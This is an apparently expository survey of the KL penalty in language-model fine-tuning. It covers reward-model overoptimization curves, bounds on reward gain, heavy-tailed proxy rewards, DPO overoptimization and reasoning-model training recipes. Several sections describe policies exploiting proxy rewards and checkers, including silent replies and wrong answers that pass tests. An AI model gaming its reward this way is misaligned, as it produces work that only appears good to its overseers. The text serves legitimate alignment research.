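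A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behavior that the base produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token. When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the average per token fell, but empty replies were at least as frequent.

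The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no one can build, and the experiment did not test the theorem's assumption that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple. The failure seen in the experiment, silence, is also mild. But the experiment does show that a tuned policy can find a rare, simple pattern in its base and stay in it with little penalty for diverging from the base.

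Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to limits on total variation, which measures differences between probabilities rather than their ratios. Under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. KL divergence at least rules out actions the reference would never take. They propose anchoring to a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, in which case the model would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. With a suitable setting, a model that stays close to this imitator is, with high probability, at least as close to the trusted people, but no one yet knows how to build a practical version.

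## What do measured curves of reward against KL show?

As training moves a policy away from its reference, the true reward typically rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The peak is higher when the reward model is larger or was trained on more comparisons. In the best-known experiment, an explicit KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the peak.

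### Measuring true reward with a gold model

Drawing such a curve requires the true reward of many policies, and asking people to judge each one would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw pairs of answers from the starting policy, and mark the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred.
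2. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
3. Optimize the policy against the proxy.
4. Along the way, record the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, its proxy reward and its gold reward.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most experiments started from a 1.2-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family, already tuned on example answers. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth of them for validation. They normalized the gold reward so that its variance was 1 and the starting policy's average reward was 0.

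Here, KL divergence measures how much optimization has taken place. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which someone keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability, which is 4.6 nats for a probability of 1%.

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. The starting policy generates n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward.

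The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with density n uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Ties in the reward make the true divergence smaller. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is an upper bound under fairly general conditions.

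### Two fitted formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R followed

- R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling,
- R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well.

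Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in plots, so the table applies the reinforcement-learning formula to invented values, a = 0.6 and b = 0.25.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
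| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 121 | 11 | 0.01 |

Reward peaks at a KL of 16.4 nats. By 64 nats the policy has lost more than a third of its gain, and by 121 nats it is about as good as the model it started from. The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises the peak reward from 1.01 to 1.48.

Larger reward models had this effect. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a single value of a fitted all the proxies, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did not help, but one pass over four times as many helped a lot.

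Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting reward, so comparing different methods at equal KL is misleading. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

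One of their examples shows overoptimization in a single answer. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado full of sharp debris, had a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, so the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

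### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a given proxy reward, the average gold reward is then

proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

This is the shrinkage formula from the one-number case. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls.

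The curve falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length and keep favoring it where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of b.

If so, fresh comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained before each, would raise the final gold reward by b d log k over a single stage, provided that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. With b = 0.25 and d = 4, two stages instead of one would add 0.69. They did not test this prediction, but an experiment with human raters is consistent with it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from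 Human Feedback* (2022) compared two runs that each used about 44,000 comparisons. One run used only comparisons from the original dataset, while the other drew two thirds of its comparisons from models already improved with earlier reward models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run.

### The penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. In one set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's weight. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but it did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. Stopping an unpenalized run when it reached the same divergence would have given the same gold reward.

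Idealized theory predicts this. Müller and Cayci show that an ideal run without a penalty passes through every regularized optimum, so the penalty only determines where on that path the policy ends up.

The real runs did not follow the ideal path exactly. At a given divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones. This makes sense because the penalty pushes the policy toward the regularized optimum, which has the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence. But their gold reward was not measurably higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

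The penalty limited the damage from errors in the reward only by limiting how far the policy moved. This complicates the common view that the penalty protects against those errors. Early stopping and a penalty both require the developer to choose one number, and neither method shows where the peak is. A penalty has the practical advantage of keeping the policy near the chosen point if training runs too long.

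The finding comes from one policy size and one reward-model size, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO itself also slows the policy's drift from the starting model, because it penalizes large moves away from a recent version of the policy. The researchers do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

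### Why the finding does not test the sample-efficiency theorems

The fast-rate theorems hold β fixed and describe how the shortfall on the regularized objective shrinks as ratings accumulate. In this experiment, Gao and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed, varied β, and measured gold reward without the penalty. A flat result on gold reward is therefore compatible with either a 1/n rate or a slower one on the regularized objective.

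The experiment also made a different comparison from the theorems, which contrast the penalty with plain reward maximization. It compared penalized and unpenalized runs at the same divergence from their starting point, so it was comparing two ways of anchoring.

The theorems also assume noisy ratings and a true reward that belongs to the learner's class of reward functions. The gold model's labels contained no noise, and a small proxy probably cannot reproduce a gold model with 6 billion parameters however many labels it gets. To test the theorems directly, researchers would have to train policies at the same β on datasets of different sizes and use the gold reward to measure how far each policy falls short of the regularized optimum.

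### A ceiling proportional to √KL

Both fitted formulas use the square root of the divergence, and there is a mathematical reason for this. An inequality from the discussion of the true reward says that for any function f of the answers,

E_π[f] − β KL(π, π₀) ≤ β log E_π₀[exp(f/β)].

This holds for every positive β, whatever penalty the developers used in training. Let f be the reward minus its average under the reference, and write t for 1/β. The left side then contains the policy's gain in reward, and rearranging gives

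gain ≤ KL/t + (1/t) log E_π₀[exp(t(r − average))].

Now suppose that the reward has light tails under the reference, in the sense that the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies the condition exactly. The bound becomes KL/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ. This leaves

gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

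With σ = 1, a policy can gain at most 1.4 at a divergence of 1 nat, 2.8 at 4 nats and 5.7 at 16 nats. Doubling the maximum gain requires four times the divergence. Mroueh notes that this limit depends only on the rewards of the reference's own answers, so a better training algorithm cannot raise it. The limit is higher for a reference that gives excellent answers more often than a bell curve would allow, because it includes an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

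The regularized optimum reaches the bound when rewards under the reference are normally distributed. It then shifts the whole reward distribution upward by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Substituting this divergence into the bound gives exactly σ²/β.

The same bound applies to the true reward, with σ measured on that reward. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula violates this bound very close to the starting policy, where the formula's slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably does not hold there.

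Measured curves had suggested a limit of this shape before anyone applied the bound to language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, proxy reward rose roughly linearly with √KL for policies of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that, for a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change and the divergence in proportion to its square. The paper also guesses that the line might be an upper bound. Light-tailed rewards do have an upper bound of this form, but the slope of a measured line can be well below σ√2.

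Their penalty weight was only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. They said the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

They also found a way to detect overoptimization without a gold model. They split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. Early in training, the two reward models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, and the effect was stronger for small reward models. The test can miss errors that both models share. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the policies saw large improvements during training, but their ratings did not match the reward models'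 predictions.

### How the amount of data limits the gain

The √KL ceiling on reward gains rises without limit as the trained model moves away from its base, but a learner with few comparisons cannot know which distant answers are good. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds this limit. In the paper's model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt.

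The argument is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The learner knows nothing about any other answer, so it can do no better than to pick the best of these. The best of N normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation. Combining this with the √KL ceiling gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

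With p = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the gain is at most 3.3σ. Moving further than 5.3 nats from the reference cannot raise this limit. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the limit is 4.5σ, so 100 times as much data raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues proved that well-chosen comparisons can achieve gains of this order, even with noisy labels.

The bound predicts that true reward levels off as KL grows, rather than falling. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy with a higher expected proxy reward also has a higher expected true reward. This is not guaranteed when the proxy is a neural network trained on comparisons.

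Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. They got similar results when they reweighted the reference's answers by exp(r/β), which approximates the regularized optimum.

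The growth is slow, but its exact form is less certain. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The experiments involved no policy training or human labels.

This slow growth is consistent with the fast rates, which concern a fixed target. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the rewards of different answers are unrelated, so each new comparison mainly adds candidates to choose from, and the best achievable reward keeps rising.

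### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The ceiling fails if extreme rewards are too common under the reference. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

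The construction changes the reference only by raising the total probability of answers whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. If that probability rises from q to some small share s, the divergence is at most s log(s/q). In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than the threshold, so raising the threshold and lowering s in inverse proportion keeps the gain in proxy reward about the same while the divergence shrinks toward zero.

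Suppose the reference's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1.

| Threshold | Probability under the reference (q) | New share (s) | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 1.5 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 |

In the last row, the policy gains 150 units of proxy reward at a divergence of 0.003 nats. If the true reward has light tails, the √KL ceiling still applies to it and limits its gain to 0.08 standard deviations. If the proxy reward instead followed a bell curve, a policy that 10% of the time gave answers 10 standard deviations above the average would gain only about 1 standard deviation of proxy reward, at a divergence of 5 nats.

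A larger β does not solve the problem, because with a heavy-tailed proxy the sum Z in the closed form is infinite. No regularized optimum exists, and the objective has no upper limit for any β. The chi-squared penalty, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested in language-model training, is much more sensitive than the KL penalty. In the last row of the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion.

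The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for one ambiguous result on random sequences.

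Next they searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, but would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the base model because the sequence is so improbable. A stronger search might find worse cases, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

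Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the regularized optimum's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. For example, if the proxy overrates only mediocre answers, selecting for ever higher proxy reward favors mediocre answers, even if the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

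Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This is harmless if extreme scores are always mistakes. But if a stock-trading agent's reward were its capped profit, the reward would not reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

### The same hump in direct preference methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its curves have the same shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, SLiC and IPO, with seven values of β for each. SLiC replaces DPO's loss with a hinge loss, and IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

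The models' win rate rose and then fell as their final divergence from the reference grew. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference, and their win rate started to fall almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference than the other methods at the same β, and with the largest model its win rate fell little or not at all.

With a weak penalty, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. Repetition cannot explain the decline, because the models had not yet seen any comparison twice.

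Gao's reinforcement-learning formula, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these results well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these data do not show which of the two formulas is right.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the model ranked the recorded pairs was clearly related to its win rate, so a developer who wants to find the peak has to judge the model's answers at several points along the curve. Correcting for a bias toward long answers changed the curve, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

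### What newer experiments have confirmed

Later sources also report the hump. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured performance against KL for DPO and several variants, with β between 0.01 and 0.5, and describes humped curves as common in direct methods. For reinforcement learning, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps rising while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

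*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also supports the finding that the distance from the base model matters more than the method used to reach it, at least for similar methods. It varied the penalty weight for PPO and for a new algorithm that learns the value of each token under a KL penalty. At the end of training, the two had almost the same relation between reward and KL, and the remaining differences looked mostly like noise. However, the reward was the reward model's score on held-out prompts, and both algorithms used a penalty, so the result does not show whether a penalty improves the true reward at a given divergence.

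Later theoretical work gives a similar account of best-of-n sampling. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version, which usually but not always keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward. Always keeping the top answer is best if the proxy is accurate, but an intermediate selection strength is best if the proxy has errors. Stronger selection raises the possible gain but also magnifies those errors.

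Researchers still rely on gold models, which also make errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) built one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it agreed with people's choices on 75.2% of held-out comparisons. Part of the disagreement is noise in the human labels, but a gold model may also share biases with the proxy, such as scoring long answers too highly. In that case, the gold curve would keep rising after people stopped seeing improvement.

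The KL penalty in such experiments is often weak, and *DAPO* (2025) drops it for tasks with checkable answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used β = 0.005 for 600 steps of reinforcement learning and checked 10% of the training samples against a gold reward. It calls the difference between the standardized proxy and gold rewards "rent", and reports that frequent audits with the gold reward, combined with fines, reduce it.

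## Does training on checkable answers still need the penalty?

Training on checkable answers in mathematics and programming apparently doesn't need the KL penalty. Several well-documented training recipes from 2025 and 2026 give the penalty a tiny weight or drop it, and their models still improved a great deal. But none of these reports compares two runs that differ only in the penalty, so we can't tell from them how much it would have helped or hurt. Even without the penalty, the base still influences the trained model, because the model starts from the base's weights and learns from answers it already gives.

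### What a checker changes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example, the model R1-Zero. The company DeepSeek trained it from a pretrained base using only reinforcement learning, with the GRPO algorithm. Each training step used 32 questions.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question.
2. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A second rule rewards the right format.
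3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58.
4. An update makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

The bound on true reward derived earlier implies that the best β is proportional to the size of the proxy's errors. A good checker makes few errors, which suggests a small β. Its reward is also capped at 1, so a wrong answer that passes earns the same as a correct one, whereas a learned reward model may score a bad answer above every good one.

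Checker errors can still matter on hard problems. When β is near zero, the regularized optimum is the base model's distribution conditioned on passing the check. If the base model gives correct answers 40% of the time and wrong answers that pass 1% of the time, 2.4% of the trained model's answers will be wrong. If it gives correct answers only 1% of the time and still gives wrong answers that pass 1% of the time, half of the trained model's answers will be wrong.

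DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards because it had seen learned reward models exploited during large-scale training. It used learned reward models in a later stage to make R1 more helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to the same problem.

A checker also tests only part of what developers want. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether another model could reach the answer from that reasoning. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

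Making the checker more accurate doesn't always help. In *JustRL* (2025), the base recipe for a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a score of 55%. Adding a penalty for very long answers lowered the plateau to 50%, and also adding a checker designed to reject fewer correct solutions lowered it further, to 45%. One explanation in the paper is that the original, stricter checker gave more nuanced guidance. These look like single runs, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

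### Why long training raises the cost

In principle, a model can become accurate without diverging much from its base. Even if the base succeeds only once in a million tries, the closest policy that is always correct is only about 14 nats away. The inherited bias is at most β log(1/ρ), where β is the penalty weight and ρ is the base's success rate. At R1-Zero's penalty weight of 0.001, this limit is a negligible 0.014.

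Real training moves the model much further from the reference, because the model also changes in ways that don't affect correctness and its answers get longer. R1-Zero learned to write hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Suppose a 10,000-token answer diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, or 500 nats in total. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. For a 500-token answer with the same divergence per token, the penalty would be only 0.025.

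The size of this effect depends on the algorithm. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so a policy can reduce the total penalty by writing shorter answers. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may keep answers from getting longer. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, so each token is penalized for its own divergence but not for divergence later in the answer.

The penalty also requires the reference model's probability for every training token, so developers have to keep that second model in memory and run it.

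### Which recipes keep the penalty?

*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model trained for long reasoning can move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, says that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a reference copy isn't worth the compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of fully open models, calls removing the penalty common practice and says that doing so allows freer updates and caused neither overoptimization nor instability.

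The table gives scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest, before and after reinforcement learning. Each score is an average for a single attempt.

| Recipe | Starting model | Penalty weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek-V3 base | 0.001 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | near 0% | 50% |
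| *Magistral* (Medium) | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| *Olmo 3* (3.1 Think 32B) | Model already tuned with DPO | 0 | 76.0% | 80.6% |

DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so even R1-Zero was only loosely tied to its original base.

These gains show that a model can improve greatly without a penalty, but not that removing it helped, because the starting models, data and length of training all differ. The closest comparison uses a single base, Qwen2.5-32B, on which DeepSeek's own recipe had scored 47%. *DAPO* reached 50% in half as many steps, but it made several changes besides removing the penalty. Its table of improvements starts from plain GRPO at 30% and attributes the 20 points gained to changes in clipping, sampling, the treatment of long answers and loss averaging, with no separate row for removing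 the penalty.

The policy still diverges from the base model under a penalty of the usual size. But much of that divergence may be unnecessary for getting the right answers, so it is also a weaker argument against the penalty than it sounds.

Later that year, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but reported that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. It doesn't publish the scores behind this finding. The model was trained on mathematics, agent tasks and general questions in one stage, and a learned model scored the answers to the general questions, so a single penalty weight would have had to suit rewards of very different reliability.

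Papers from 2026 often set the penalty's weight to zero without discussion. *DeepTool* (2026) does so for a model that uses tools, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does so for mathematics training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### A flaw in the usual penalty

Some of the benefit of dropping the penalty may come from dropping a bad estimate of it. GRPO recipes usually estimate the divergence at each token as

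w − log w − 1, where w = π₀/π,

the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The average of w over the policy's own tokens is 1, so the average of the whole expression is exactly KL(π, π₀). But training uses the expression's gradient, and that is wrong even though the average is right.

1. Differentiating the expression for a sampled token gives (1 − w) times the gradient of log π.
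2. The correct gradient of KL(π, π₀) has log(π/π₀), or −log w, in place of 1 − w.
3. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.1. Then w is 1,000. The correct factor is −6.9, but the usual estimate has −999.

When the policy samples such a token, the penalty pushes its probability up about 145 times too hard. Averaged over many samples, the usual gradient is that of forward KL, not reverse KL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the noisy updates can degrade answers and destabilize training. It corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample. A fair test of the penalty would need this correction or another estimator with the right gradient.

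### When removing a penalty made training collapse

In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without its KL penalty collapsed on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 prevented this.

However, these models were trained from scratch, so they had no base. The penalty measured the policy's distance from the recent snapshot that had generated the current batch of answers. The algorithm needed this penalty because it reused each batch for several updates, and the answers became less representative of the policy with each update. The result is therefore evidence for limiting how far a policy moves between batches. Most recipes without a reference penalty also limit this in some way.

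### Tokens where the base is unsure

A penalty can also slow learning by treating every token alike. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) studied this with a small GPT-2 model of 85 million parameters. The model was first trained to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

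The model's mistakes clustered on a few *critical tokens*, where it had to process a digit that shorter numbers don't have. It tended to continue as if the number were shorter, and whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, its final answer was wrong too. The pretrained model was also less certain about these tokens than about the others, by 0.33 for N = 3 and 0.13 for N = 7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

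The modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by a power of the base's certainty,

[(H_max − H)/H_max]ᵇ,

where H is the entropy of the base's prediction, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and b is a chosen exponent. To illustrate with invented values, take 20 possible characters and b = 10. If the base is split evenly between two characters, the token gets 7% of the normal penalty. If it gives one character 99% and another 1%, the token gets 83%. The policy can thus change its mind cheaply where the base was unsure, and pays almost the full price elsewhere.

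The modified penalty clearly outperformed the standard one on a model pretrained on up to seven digits and then trained on eight. With the modified penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, while with the standard penalty it often fell back to where it had started. The advantage held for a wide range of exponents.

Despite its title, the paper keeps the penalty and changes where it applies. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help where the base is confidently wrong. In the chewing-gum example, if the base gave the myth 99% of the time, the modified penalty would hold the trained model to it almost as firmly as the original one. They tested the method only on addition with a small model.

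### What keeps a model near its base without a penalty?

A model trained on its own answers can only reinforce answers it already sometimes gives, which limits how far it moves from its base. Suppose the base gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a common correct solution 30% of the time and a rare correct solution 10% of the time. Here are three policies that are correct 99% of the time.

| Policy | Common solution | Rare solution | KL to base |
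|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 74.3% | 24.8% | 0.86 |
| Trained on its own answers | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.02 |
| Trained to imitate the rare solution | 0% | 99% | 2.23 |

The second row shows plain policy-gradient training in an idealized form, with exact gradients, tiny steps and a separate adjustable score for each answer. Even without a penalty, the policy ends up only slightly further from the base than necessary. Imitating examples from elsewhere can move it much further, because the base may rarely produce those examples.

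*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this difference explains why models trained by reinforcement learning lose less of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, even when both perform similarly on the new task. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the base, measured on the new task. If this is right, on-policy training provides much of the protection that people expect from the penalty.

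In the example, on-policy training also loses the original balance between the two correct solutions. Each update raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the odds of the common solution against the rare one grow from 3:1 to 24:1. The regularized optimum would keep the odds at 3:1, as would the idealized natural policy gradient that Müller and Cayci analyzed, but ordinary training doesn't follow that gradient's path exactly.

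### Clipping limits speed, not distance

Most of these recipes also use *clipping*, which PPO introduced. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved past a limit in the direction the reward favors, typically above 1.2 or below 0.8, the token no longer contributes to the update.

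*DAPO* points out that this restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the next batch, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. In early runs, the policy's answers quickly became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept them more varied, and *Magistral* uses similar values.

Clipping doesn't anchor a model to its base, because it compares the model only with its version at the start of each batch. If a token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it can rise from 1% to 95% in about 25 batches. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, which permits an elevenfold increase per batch. DeepSeek found that low values discarded updates from many tokens and hurt performance, while high values risked instability.

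Other safeguards also work over the short term. Mistral found that performance dropped when it split each batch into more than two parts and updated the model after each, because the later updates used answers generated before the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores incorrect answers that have become too improbable under the current policy, and reports that this stabilizes some otherwise unstable runs.

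### What do models forget without a penalty?

Magistral Medium, which was trained without the penalty, mostly kept the skills that its reward didn't cover, which suggests that the penalty isn't essential for preserving old abilities. After training on text-only mathematics and code, its score on following instructions rose from 86.8 to 87.4, and its score on calling software functions rose from 87.2 to 87.4. It also improved on several tests that involve images, by 12 points on one of them, although it had seen no images during this training.

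Skills also carried over between mathematics and programming. When Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, the model's score on a programming test rose from 22.7% to 38.3%.

The longest run in *Olmo 3* gives a less tidy picture. The researchers first stopped after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
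| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning undid the DPO stage's gain in the chat score, returning it to exactly its earlier value. The fall is far larger than the test's usual variation of about 1.2 points. The training included chat, judged by another language model, so the fall may come from overoptimization of the judge rather than forgetting. The chat score of the 7-billion-parameter version rose slightly. A penalty might have prevented the larger model's decline, but it might also have reduced the gains in the other rows.

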